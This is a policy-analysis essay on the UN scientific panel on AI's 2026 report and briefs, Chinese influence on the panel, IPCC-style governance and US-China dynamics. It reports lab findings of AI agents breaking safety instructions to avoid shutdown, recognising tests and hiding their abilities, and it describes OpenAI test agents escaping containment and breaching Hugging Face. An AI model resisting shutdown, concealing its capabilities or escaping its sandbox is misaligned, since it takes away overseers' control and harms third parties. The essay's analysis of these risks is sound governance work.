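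The Group of 77 had also asked for recommendations, but India, a member of the group, wanted the panel to stick to its mandate and avoid prescribing policy. Most of the developing countries that spoke wanted the panel to pay more attention to development.

At the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, China's ambassador Jia Guide spoke on bridging AI divides, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026). China had already taken up this theme. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus, and *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) calls AI an international public good. Later in July 2026, in a speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for a "just and equitable" system of AI governance.

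### Catastrophic harm and control in the first report

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. Its members had met for three days in Madrid and more than 60 times online. They concluded that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods for managing the risks, and that this gap may lead to catastrophic outcomes.

One danger is that people with little expertise could use advanced systems to commit fraud or attack computer networks. The members were less sure about biological weapons. They found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents, but that scientists have a poor understanding of how much this raises the chance of a deliberate pandemic.

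The other part is loss of control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

- AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, sometimes break their instructions. In laboratory tests, some have violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown.
- Tests may miss this, since models can often recognise them, as Bengio's team had also reported.
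- Agents are taking over parts of AI research. On one set of research engineering tasks they beat human experts at jobs of up to two hours, though they succeeded less often at eight-hour ones. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code.
- If AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, people will have less time to fix the first two problems.

The members gave no probability for a loss of control. They noted that the results on research tasks were already out of date and should be treated as a minimum. The case is weakest where it moves from laboratory behaviour to catastrophe, since a model that resists shutdown in a staged test may lack the means to do so elsewhere. But a company can't assume that a model lacks the means if the model can also hide its abilities.

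Before publication, each member could refuse to sign off on the report and have the disagreement printed at the end, but Bengio told the Assembly that nobody did. Wang and Song therefore did not dissent from a report that warns of catastrophe and of losing control of AI. This is some evidence that Chinese and Western experts can agree on these risks, though members endorsed the report broadly rather than every sentence in it.

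It was also easier for them than for Yungui Yang, who kept his name off a WHO report that discussed a possible accident in a Chinese laboratory. The UN panel's report gives as its most detailed example of dangerous AI a model from the American company Anthropic that finds flaws in software.

### The Hugging Face breach and the routes to AI capacity

Ten days after the report appeared, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not notice it for days, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). The panel published its first thematic brief, on the breach, on 21 September as world leaders gathered in New York.

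Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) reports that the brief offers two interpretations. The default one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards had not kept up with the agents' abilities. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The difference matters for policy because better-isolated test systems would largely solve the first problem but might not hold against an agent that understands them and plans around them. The panel left open whether today's safeguards would work in that case.

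It also suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, because one company's failure could spread across borders. Chinese state media reported all this plainly, which was easy because both companies were American.

The second brief, on development, came out on 22 November, the day before an AI safety summit in Barbados. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) lists three options for a country that wants to benefit from AI: using existing systems, adapting openly available models or building its own. The panel advised choosing according to the problem, the resources available and national priorities. It considered data the most reusable investment and the most neglected, and found that a country can adapt an open language model at modest cost with rented computers and well-chosen local data.

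### Where the panel's work matches China's priorities

The November brief in particular resembles what Chinese diplomats had asked for, but the match is only partial.

| Subject | What Chinese officials asked for | What the panel wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity-building | A core place in the panel's work | Access to AI is not enough without skills, data and institutions |
| Open models | More sharing of open-source technology | They help countries adapt AI to local needs, but nobody can recall them after release |
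| Advice | Practical, actionable recommendations | Evidence and options, with no formal recommendations |
| Control of AI agents | Nothing specific in the June statement | No reliable method exists; subject of the first brief |

The overlap on capacity-building is very weak evidence of Chinese influence, since dozens of governments wanted the same thing and the resolution itself covers opportunities as well as risks. The report's treatment of open models does not simply favor Beijing either. It describes developers' ability to prevent misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed ones. Chinese companies that publish their models and American companies that keep theirs closed could both object to that description.

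The November brief is more favourable to open models. It suggests that countries can avoid many AI risks by building narrow systems or adapting open-weight models. This is convincing for narrow systems, which can't do much outside their task, but less so for adapted models, because the July report warned that adapting a model can weaken or remove its safeguards.

Better evidence of influence would be a passage that only China wanted, or a draft that changed after a Chinese member objected. Chinese officials might, for example, welcome criticism of American limits on chip exports. The July report comes closest to such criticism when it argues that wider access to computing power would reduce the "coercive power" of withdrawing it. But many countries that depend on foreign suppliers worry about losing access, so even that passage is inconclusive.

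### An IPCC for AI

The UN panel is new and governments can still change its rules, so they may decide to make it more like the IPCC. Oweke sees the same trade-off between legitimacy and credibility that Bolin and Haas disagreed about. Too much government involvement damages credibility, but policymakers may not use the findings if governments are involved too little.

No government has had to agree to anything in the panel's reports, so each can praise the parts it likes and ignore the rest. If the Chinese and American governments had both approved a sentence stating that nobody can reliably control advanced AI agents, neither could easily dismiss it afterwards.

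The most obvious drawback is how long assessments take. An IPCC cycle lasts six or seven years, and the equivalent body for biodiversity, IPBES, needs about three. The panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double about ten times in six years, a roughly thousandfold increase, so an assessment on the IPCC's schedule would describe systems that hardly anyone still used.

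This is a stronger argument against the IPCC's cycle than against approval itself, since governments could in principle approve a ten-page summary every year. The more serious problem with approval is that any determined delegation could refuse to accept a sentence, as China and Saudi Arabia did in Brussels over a confidence level. A government whose companies publish open models could try to remove the warning that nobody can recall them after release. Another could try to remove criticism of safety tests that companies design for themselves.

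The panel's independence also has drawbacks. Governments could not agree on detailed working rules for it, so they left them out of the resolution. At the IPCC and IPBES, member governments set the rules on matters such as conflicts of interest and how experts prepare reports. The AI panel's members had to devise their own procedures within months while also writing a report. Britain urged them in February to publish their procedures, and in June it was still asking whether they would publish their methods.

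The UN also has a larger role than some governments intended. Oweke reports that these governments did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to serve as the secretariat, but the office now coordinates the secretariat. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content, which gives its members some protection.

Keeping governments out does not end the pressure to soften a text. Ressa told the Assembly that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". But a lone dissenter can't hold up the report, as a delegation can at the IPCC. Thematic briefs are quicker to produce than annual reports, but Oweke notes that they undergo less scientific scrutiny, and the panel released the one on Hugging Face as an unedited advance version.

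Some proposals would avoid the choice by creating two tracks. Independent scientists would report frequently on the risks of advanced AI, and a UN process with more government involvement would cover its wider effects on society and development. Scientists could then publish a warning without waiting for diplomats, and governments would still have an assessment they considered their own.

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel now look a little like those two tracks, but they are not very separate. Bengio leads both, and Ressa told the Assembly that the panel had relied on the earlier report's account of AI's abilities and risks. A mistake in one could therefore reappear in the other. Governments approve neither text, so the UN track also lacks the commitment that government approval is supposed to bring.

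The resolution offers a limited substitute. The second Global Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance before the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. Diplomats would then negotiate over how to respond to the evidence instead of over the evidence itself. This seems a better division of labour than the IPCC's, provided the most important governments take part.

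### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States may not take part. More than 30 delegations, including China's, spoke at the Assembly's June session with the co-chairs, but the American delegation did not. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, compared with China's 15 per cent. The US government has the most authority over the leading companies, so the panel's reports will have less effect on how those companies are regulated if Washington disregards them.

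American opposition to the panel has less effect on the writing of its reports. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are members, so Chinese and American scientists still have to agree on what the evidence shows. These scientists do not speak for their governments, and that would be true even if the United States had voted in favour.

The panel's access to evidence could suffer more. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes two technical reports on the breach, one by OpenAI and one by METR and Redwood Research, outside groups that OpenAI had enlisted. The panel can't order a company to hand over records. A supportive American government could press companies to cooperate, but one that considers the panel illegitimate has little reason to.

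The dispute also lets China look cooperative while giving up little. Supporting the panel does not commit Beijing to any policy, and China is not among the donors that the panel thanked for its first report. Those donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder. The Fudan essay says that rich countries and a few foundations still pay for most bodies of this kind and argues that they should give more.

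*China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation* (Zhao, 2026) reports that foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called for dialogue and warned against making AI a field of confrontation between major powers. China and the United States can also discuss AI directly, and Fortune's newsletter of 1 September mentions Chinese demands on AI before a summit between them. Bilateral talks can deal with military AI, which the panel may not discuss, and officials can make promises there that no panel member could make.

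The panel could still help such talks by giving both sides a risk assessment that Chinese and American scientists have already accepted. American negotiators could use it despite Washington's vote, but citing a body that their own government has called an overreach would be awkward.
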